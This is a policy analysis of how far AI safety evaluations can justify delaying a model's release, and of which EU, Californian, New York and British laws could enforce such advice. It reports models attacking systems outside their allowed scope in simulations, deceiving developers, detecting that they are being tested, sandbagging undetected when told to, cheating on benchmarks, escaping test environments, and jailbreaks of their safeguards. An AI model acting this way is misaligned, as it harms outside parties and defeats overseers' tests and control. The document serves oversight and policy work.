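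## Whether tests can justify stopping a release

OpenAI had two good reasons to keep GPT-6 Astra on sale after UK AISI's test results. The attacks in the tests happened in a simulation, and the testers had switched off the classifiers that protect the public version. An evaluator who advises against a release will often hear similar objections, and has only a few weeks to gather evidence that can answer them.

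In that time, evaluators can often show that a model can do something dangerous. They have much more trouble showing that it can't, or predicting how it will behave with real customers. Such evidence can fairly often justify a short delay but will rarely justify a permanent stop.

### The simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI ran the test. The model got a hacking exercise with a defined target and, in most scenarios, a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. It also had internet access that looked accidental. Other AI models simulated the computers, websites and people it dealt with, so nothing it did reached the outside world. The researchers generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times.

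GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Many runs ended while the model was stuck on a CAPTCHA or had no email address, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

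How often the model attacked outsiders depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. The standard version listed the networks it could attack, which did not include the public internet. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most trouble in early testing, the model attacked outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added a line stating that anything not listed was out of scope, the model did so in 4 of 49 runs. OpenAI could fairly argue that clear instructions prevent most of the problem, but customers often write unclear ones.

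OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, found less unwanted behavior in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes extremely hard hacking problems with a deliberately planted easier route to a solution through off-limits equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also had both models redo a step in 54,218 tasks from its employees' programming work. It counted 34 flags for seriously unwanted behavior by GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

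GPT-6 Astra therefore looks worse than its predecessor in UK AISI's test and better in OpenAI's. Both results could be right, because a model may have learned to leave the equipment around a test alone but not strangers on the internet. An official who had seen only one set of results would have been far too confident about which model was safer.

UK AISI's figure also changed within a month. The system card OpenAI published at launch on 3 September gives attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. On 28 September, UK AISI published a rate of 29 percent. Its researchers had made the simulation more realistic after their early tests, which may explain much of the increase, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same behavior. If a rule had required a delay at 20 percent, whether the release was delayed would have depended on which version of the test was ready in time.

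### Models that notice the test

A model may detect that it is in a simulation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days. For two of those days, it could also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. In 50.6 percent of samples at the highest reasoning setting, the chain of thought mentioned that this was a test. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5.

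Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests of GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time to test it. In one test, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher.

This awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model may behave better in a test than elsewhere if it has learned to score well with graders, or worse if it believes its surroundings are fake and so expects no real victims. Souly and colleagues think this belief may have led to some of the simulated attacks, but they still find the behavior concerning. The system card mentions earlier incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated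 and then went beyond their assigned targets.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. UK AISI later published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. Testing in a simulation avoids this danger but gives the company a reason to doubt the result.

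Reading the chain of thought helps testers spot a model that is faking its behavior, but OpenAI found this less reliable for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models. When OpenAI told the model to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. This is no evidence that the model hides its abilities without being told to, but it does make a low score on a dangerous task less reassuring.

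### When a model cheats

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different estimates, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
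| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates range from about one and a half working days to nearly seven working weeks. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

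The best way to count these runs depends on the danger in question. A model that steals the answer has shown some skill at getting around barriers, which matters if the concern is hacking, but it hasn't shown that it can write the software.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had shared. OpenAI also had a right to review METR's post. METR didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it warns that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

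Government evaluators have the same problem. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested for cheating tried it at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of the tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Asking the models about it didn't help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. NIST reports that CAISI found models using leaked solutions and exploiting how its tests were graded.

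UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated a published score. This takes time, and UK AISI warns that pressure to work quickly may prevent the checks that a high-confidence result needs. In the three-week case, an evaluator who gets an alarming score at the end of the second week might need the third week to find out whether cheating inflated it.

### What a few weeks leave out

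A model's measured ability tends to rise with the effort testers put in. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks in April 2026, it allowed up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) per attempt, and the model was still improving at that limit. By May, the model had solved Cooling Tower, a previously unsolved simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

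Ten attempts are also too few to rule out an occasional success, and an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If a model succeeds 10 percent of the time, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. An evaluator would need 29 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

Running more attempts is fairly cheap. GPT-6 Astra's median solution of UK AISI's hardest network took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so 29 similar attempts would cost about $12,400 and could run at the same time. People's time is scarcer, and UK AISI spent five months building that network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. So an evaluator who discovers a new kind of danger three weeks before launch will have to measure it with existing tests.

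Interpreting a finding takes time too. CAISI at first mistakenly thought the two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent were harmless, and would have said so in a report written at that stage.

Companies often give testers a near-final version of a model, then keep training it or adjusting its safeguards. A jailbreak that works in the first week may fail against the launch version, and a late change meant to reduce needless refusals may open a new gap in the safeguards. Testers therefore need to retest safeguards on the version that customers will get. Evidence about what the model can do without safeguards usually stays valid longer, because a company can replace a classifier more easily than it can remove a skill.

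When a test finds no dangerous ability, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may be harmless or the testers may have needed another month. When a test does find one, the model has that ability, provided it didn't cheat on the test. An evaluator can therefore support a warning more easily than a claim that the model is safe.

### What the model can do and what the safeguards let through

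Even proof of a dangerous ability doesn't settle whether a company should release the model. On 1 December, UK AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. UK AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to break in.

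Its researchers had again disabled the safeguards. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, an important Windows security feature was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre told British organizations to reassess their risks. He also cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

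Another tester's results had suggested that the model's abilities were more limited. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported large gains on realistic hacking tasks, but the model solved none of the hardest ones, which Irregular labels "Elite". The two tests differ, so the results don't contradict each other. But anyone who had taken Irregular's unsolved category as the limit of the model's abilities would have been proved wrong in December.

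OpenAI agreed that GPT-6 Astra was dangerous without safeguards. In its own tests, the model built an attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached Critical, the level in its safety framework that calls for the strictest safeguards, and released it after strengthening them. If an institute had advised against the release only because of the model's hacking ability, it would have been repeating what OpenAI already accepted. The useful dispute would have been about whether the safeguards were good enough.

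UK AISI's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined for its 2025 trends report. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. If any jailbreak were enough to stop a release, evaluators would have to oppose every model. So they also need to report how much work the jailbreak took and what an attacker would gain from it.

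### Four criteria for judging a jailbreak

Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the harmful ones. An attacker can therefore get past a classifier without gaining anything dangerous, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, which makes it less serious than a universal jailbreak.

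After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common way to score jailbreaks. Anthropic published four criteria on 30 June 2026 and described them as a work in progress.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | The jailbreak can greatly speed up even an expert's work |
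| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is well known and available online |

Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would score low on capability gain, because much weaker models produced the same exploit. The criteria apply to the jailbreak that someone has found, not to a more powerful version that officials may fear.

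The scores would improve an evaluator's report, since "we got past the safeguards" could describe anything from a curiosity to an emergency. But the published version has no formula for combining them and sets no threshold for delaying a launch. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin emergency measures as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak already being used to help devastate power grids or banks, which offers little guidance for deciding whether to launch a model.

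Two of the criteria also cause problems because scores on them can change over time. Discoverability can go from low to high within hours if someone posts the technique online, so an evaluator advising on a release should probably assume that somebody eventually will. Capability gain depends on what other tools can already do, so once one company releases a dangerous model, an equally dangerous rival adds less and scores lower. That is a sensible way to measure the effect of one more release, but overall risk could keep rising without any single model ever looking unacceptable.

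The criteria also cover only misuse by people. GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in UK AISI's simulation without anyone jailbreaking it, and there is no similar scale for deciding how often a model may do that before a company should withhold it from release.

### How much evidence a delay needs

In a hypothetical example, suppose 5 percent of new models are too dangerous to release in their present form, and a test flags 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test flags 40 of the dangerous models and 95 of the safe ones, so only 40 of the 135 flagged models, about 30 percent, are dangerous.

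An evaluator who opposed every flagged model would be wrong about seven times in ten. But the test would still be useful, because a flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 to 30 percent, while a pass lowers it to about 1 percent. Whether 30 percent is high enough to act on depends on what the evaluator recommends and how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose releasing a dangerous model would cause $2 billion in harm. Delaying the release by a month costs $200 million, counting the company's lost sales and its customers' lost benefits, and allows a repair that prevents three-quarters of the harm. Canceling the model costs $1.5 billion and prevents all of the harm. The amounts in the table are invented and in millions of dollars. If a second test with the same error rates and independent errors also flagged the model, the probability that it is dangerous would rise to 77 percent.

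| | Delay for a month and repair | Cancel the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 200 | 1,500 |
| Expected harm prevented after one flag | 444 | 593 |
| Expected harm prevented after two flags | 1,157 | 1,542 |

After one flag, the delay prevents more than twice as much harm as it causes, while canceling the model does more harm than good. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 13 percent, and cancellation only if it is above 75 percent. Even after two flags, canceling does only slightly more good than harm, and the repair is still a much better choice. In this example, stopping the model permanently therefore makes sense only if the evidence is strong and nobody can repair the fault.

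A month's delay is valuable because engineers can repair the model and evaluators can test it again. If the company only waits and then releases the same model, most of the harm will happen a month later. A second test would clear about 94 of the 135 flagged models, and nearly all of those 94 would be safe. A longer hold needs better evidence because each extra month is roughly as burdensome as the first, while the first repair and retest usually provide most of the benefit.

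Nobody has measured how often real tests miss a dangerous model or flag a safe one. Two tests may also share a weakness, such as a simulation that models easily recognize, in which case the second flag adds much less evidence than the arithmetic implies. A severe enough harm can justify canceling a model even if the harm is unlikely. If a model might help someone cause a pandemic costing $200 billion, avoiding even a 1 percent chance of that would be worth $2 billion, more than the cost of canceling the model.

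### Companies launch on uncertain evidence too

A company can object to almost any recommendation against release on the grounds that the evidence is uncertain, but the evidence for launching is usually uncertain too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that a test with no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also reports that the model detected tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its chain of thought revealed less about its misbehavior. OpenAI launched it anyway because it judged the model better behaved overall and had added other protections.

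That may have been a reasonable decision. But if a company relies on simulations to justify a launch, it would be inconsistent to dismiss an evaluator's finding just because it came from a simulation. To reject the finding, the company has to explain why its own simulation was better.

A company can sometimes judge the safety of its model better than an outside evaluator can. It has months with the model and watches its own employees use it, while Apollo had three days. It also knows which weaknesses it has repaired since the evaluator's test. But the company earns money if it decides that the model is safe.

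The uncertainty on both sides therefore removes the assumption that a launch should go ahead unless someone can prove danger, though it doesn't prove the evaluator right. The consequences of the two possible mistakes matter more. If a company delays a safe model for a month, it loses sales and its customers go without a useful tool. Much of the damage from releasing a dangerous model will fall on people who never chose to take the risk, though the company may be able to withdraw it later.

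In the three-week case, the institute could make its evidence much harder to dismiss by sharing its transcripts with the company and repeating the attack on the final version with the classifiers on. If the attack still worked, the company could no longer argue that its safeguards would have blocked it.

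## What laws in Europe, the US states and Britain allow

A company may decide to launch a model even if an attack found in testing still works on the final version. What governments can do about it depends on where the company sells the model. The European Commission can make a company withdraw a model from the European market, but companies don't need its permission to release one there. California and New York mostly require companies to keep the promises they publish. Britain has passed no law on releasing frontier models. China requires companies to get official approval before opening an AI service to the public.

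| Law | Can a negative finding stop a release? | Who decides | How fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, normally after launch; in an emergency, perhaps before | European Commission | Probably months; an emergency order could come sooner | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Only if the company's own framework makes it wait | The company, then the state attorney general and a court | After the launch | Up to $1 million per violation |
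| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Only if the company's own framework makes it wait | The company, then state officials and a court | After the launch | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Britain | No | The company | No procedure | None |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Yes, before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | Often months | Officials can suspend the service |

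### The EU's route from a question to a recall

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, which covers the models that CAISI and UK AISI care about most. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed the threshold, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

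The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If UK AISI warned against the launch due in three weeks, and the company also planned to sell the model in Europe, the office would probably start by asking for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office can demand the company's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. That could include UK AISI's report, so European officials might read advice that the public never sees.

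If the answers aren't good enough, the office can test the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. A warning from UK AISI or CAISI has no formal status under the Act, but it might persuade the panel to raise an alert. Before testing a model, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In an urgent case, the office would presumably consult it between meetings.

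The European Commission can get far better access than the voluntary agreements promise. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the servers that run it. It can ask for everything the company's own employees can see. It can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers were doing, which an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill could hardly insist on.

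The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI companies during at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it may count against some of the best candidates, because AI companies hire many of the people who know how to test frontier models.

After that, the Commission can ask for changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what it may request "where necessary and appropriate":

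- that the provider comply with certain duties under the Act
- that it reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU
- that it restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

Only the request to reduce a risk expressly depends on an evaluation. Read literally, the law lets the Commission ask a company to withdraw a model without testing it first. A court would probably still want strong evidence for withdrawal, the harshest measure on the list, and an evaluator's report could provide some of it.

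Although this power is called a request, a company that refuses can be fined. By contrast, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, OpenAI had to guess what would happen if it refused. The Commission can also discuss the problem with the company before making a request. If the company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. For example, a company could promise to keep a feature switched off until a new classifier works.

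The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a company if it finds that the company intentionally or negligently refused a requested measure, withheld access or information, or broke the relevant rules of the Act.

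Such a fine could change the decision of the hypothetical company in the discussion of leverage, which would lose 200 million from a month's delay and valued the government's cooperation at 80 million. Before any fine, the company would be 120 million better off releasing the model without waiting. If its turnover were 20 billion, the maximum fine would be 600 million. Since 120 million is 20 percent of that, the company would wait if it thought the chance of the full fine was above 20 percent. A regulator that had never fined anyone might struggle to convince the company that the chance was that high.

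### Could the Commission act before a launch?

The AI Act's normal procedure corrects problems after release, and it is too slow for the three-week case. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. Even if the Commission sent its findings on the day of UK AISI's warning, the model could be on sale before the reply was due. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Court can also review other decisions under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* shows.

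The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests how long a contested case may take. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls it the closest precedent and notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining its powers. The proceedings began in December 2023, and the Commission fined X two years later, in December 2025. At that pace, an AI company could release several new models before it was fined over the first.

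The July 2026 regulation also gives the Commission a faster route. Before it opens formal proceedings, it can order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". On paper, this is the closest European law comes to an emergency stop before launch. Such an order requires both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie infringement, meaning that the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The regulation sets no minimum time for the company to reply to the order.

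A company could challenge such an order by arguing that a dangerous finding is not an infringement, particularly if the company has tested its model properly and disagrees about the result. It could also question whether the Commission has the power to issue the order. The AI Act required the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, but Articles 92, 93 and 101 don't mention interim orders. EU law doesn't let the Commission use implementing rules to give itself important new powers, so a judge would have to decide whether this is one. Finally, Article 101 allows fines for refusing a measure "requested under Article 93" but doesn't mention defying an interim order, so the Commission would have to rely on the broader ground of breaking the Act.

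Much of the Act also may not apply until a model reaches the market. The issue came up after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and attacked other organizations in the summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. If they are right, a company three weeks from launch could say that it hasn't yet violated the Act.

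The best argument that the Commission can act before release is that a power to keep a model off the market would be useless if it applied only after the model was released. The Commission could probably use the interim power against an imminent launch if the company's safety work had an obvious gap, such as missing tests. Using it would be harder if the company had done the work but an institute judged the risk too high.

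Most of the leading companies have also promised, in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, to put a model on the market only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories, while Meta has refused to sign. As at Seoul, each company judges the risks itself, but European officials can now demand the documents behind that judgment and test the model to see whether the judgment was reasonable.

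Any European order would cover only the European market. The company could launch in the United States on schedule and in Europe later, as American technology firms have sometimes done with other products. The company would lose some sales, but the delay would not protect Europeans from an attacker elsewhere who used the model against them.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

By early December 2026 the Commission had mostly asked questions, and it had apparently not fined any company under these rules or ordered one to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

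The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so his date is probably more reliable. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

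The Commission's language got tougher after the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market (cash, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Taken literally, that would have ruled out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical level. The Act, however, allows a developer to sell a model with dangerous abilities if it has dealt with the risks.

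On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still didn't have complete information. Virkkunen admitted that her officials had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission always starts by requesting information and that investigations could follow.

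In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Its sources said officials might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Any cases would concern past incidents, not a decision to release a particular model.

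Staffing is one reason to expect slow progress. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a policy nonprofit cited by Christoph, has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to use all the Commission's powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The Commission also has to consider how the US government might react, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

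The European powers still matter. A company that ignored UK AISI would know that the Commission could demand the report, examine the weights and eventually fine it hundreds of millions of euros. But an institute that wanted to stop a launch due in three weeks would be asking the Commission to use its most disputed power for the first time, and almost immediately.

### How California makes a safety framework enforceable

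The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turns some of a company's voluntary promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

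The framework must describe the company's risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, and how it reviews all of these when deciding whether to deploy a model. The legislature left the content of each to the company, so the framework's wording matters a great deal.

If a company's framework contains the sentence "We will not release a model above our biological risk threshold until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards," and the company launches after UK AISI gets past them, it has broken California's SB 53. A company that instead wrote "We consider the views of outside testers before release" can read UK AISI's report and launch the same day without breaking the law. Lawyers will naturally prefer the second wording, so the law may discourage the precise promises that would help an evaluator most. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months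 after SB 53 took effect, though it gave other reasons.

A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The rule doesn't require it to publish the change before it takes effect. In principle, a company could delete an inconvenient promise, launch a model the next day, and publish the change and its justification three weeks later. This would look bad, and the company would still have to avoid misleading statements in the meantime, but the law doesn't clearly forbid it.

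The definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that escapes control, or certain crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without that oversight. In the original three-week example, testers found that the model gave real help to a person breaking into networks. That finding may fall outside the law, however much damage the attack could do, because a person is directing the attack.

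When the company launches a model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and material that affects national security. If the company treats CAISI's tests as part of its own assessment, the summary should cover their results. If CAISI tested the model separately, the company could perhaps mention CAISI's involvement and leave out its advice. But the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company that boasted about the tests while hiding a warning would risk breaking this ban, much as it would risk breaking the FTC's rules.

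The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For the invented company, even a guaranteed fine of $1 million would be trivial compared with the cost of a month's delay. Publicity and later lawsuits would matter more to it, since a victim could use the violation as evidence of carelessness.

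SB 53 itself does not let any California official order the company to postpone the launch. The attorney general might instead seek an injunction under California's general ban on unlawful business practices, arguing that launching in breach of the framework is unlawful. This argument is plausible but untested, and it would only work if the framework contained a clear promise to wait.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger California bill than SB 53. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban. An evaluator's warning would have been strong evidence in court. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

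### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, had a similar history. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it only after lawmakers agreed to change it. The Senate passed the changes 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

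The final version closely follows California's. The law firm Davis Polk writes that large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their safety frameworks. In both states, a company would therefore have to wait for an evaluator before launching only if it had promised to do so. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The main difference is that New York will have a specialized supervisor. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The department has long supervised banks and insurers, and its staff could learn to read an evaluator's report critically. They could perhaps require companies to disclose more about outside tests. A rule that made companies wait for approval would probably go beyond the act, because lawmakers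 removed its ban on dangerous releases before it took effect.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. These could fix a weakness in the other two laws, which is that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company followed its framework. But companies release new models every few months, so an annual audit might find that a company had ignored a warning about a model only after its customers had stopped using it. That finding would help make the company more careful about its next release, but it would come too late to delay the launch of the audited model.

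None of the three state laws appears to let an official block a launch because an evaluator advised against it.

### The threat of federal preemption

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws. President Trump can't do this alone, but in December 2025 he directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The agencies still have to persuade a court that a particular state law is invalid. By March 2026 the White House was also urging Congress to preempt the laws, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

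The effect on an evaluator would depend on what, if anything, replaced the state laws. If Congress overrode them without a replacement, a company's framework would become a voluntary promise again, and a company that broke it would face pressure mainly from customers, investors and the FTC. If Congress replaced them with mandatory federal tests, CAISI could have more influence than it has now.

The November elections made simple preemption less likely. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centers. The outgoing Republican majority could still try to pass a preemption bill before the new Congress sits in January. After that, a bill would need Democratic votes, and Democrats would probably ask for stricter federal rules in return. Trump could veto rules he considered too strict.

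### Bills in Congress

One group of bills would make the position of testing institutes more secure without giving them power over releases. The leading example is H.R. 9363, Representative Obernolte's bill on CAISI, and it was apparently still waiting for a House vote in December 2026. Its approval in committee is only weak evidence that it will become law. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given CAISI's predecessor a legal basis, but the bill died when that Congress ended.

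The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go much further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, which has experience handling dangerous information because it runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request, including a model's code and weights. A company that didn't comply could not deploy its system, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did.

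The bill would make testing mandatory before release, but a company would only have to take part in the program, not pass the tests. A company that cooperated fully could receive an alarming result and still launch its model without breaking that rule. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing, and Congress would then have to decide whether to adopt it.

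The fine is also a fairly weak deterrent. At the minimum rate, a month of defiance would cost the invented company $30 million, far less than it would lose by waiting. The ban would matter more, because large customers don't like buying a product that is illegal to sell. The bill had apparently not become law by December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act and Representative Lieu's bill, which would let cabinet departments restrict a dangerous model, had apparently not passed either.

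All of these bills expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Supporters can reintroduce them the same week, but they have to start again with new committees and new majorities. Until something passes, federal AI policy largely reflects the June executive order's refusal to create a licensing system. Export controls are the large exception.

### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a few months later that the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. By December 2026 Parliament had not passed such a law.

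Even Kyle's version would have done little in the three-week case, because a company that had to give UK AISI its model could still launch after hearing the results. But the law would have guaranteed the institute access to the next model, so it could have been blunter about the current one.

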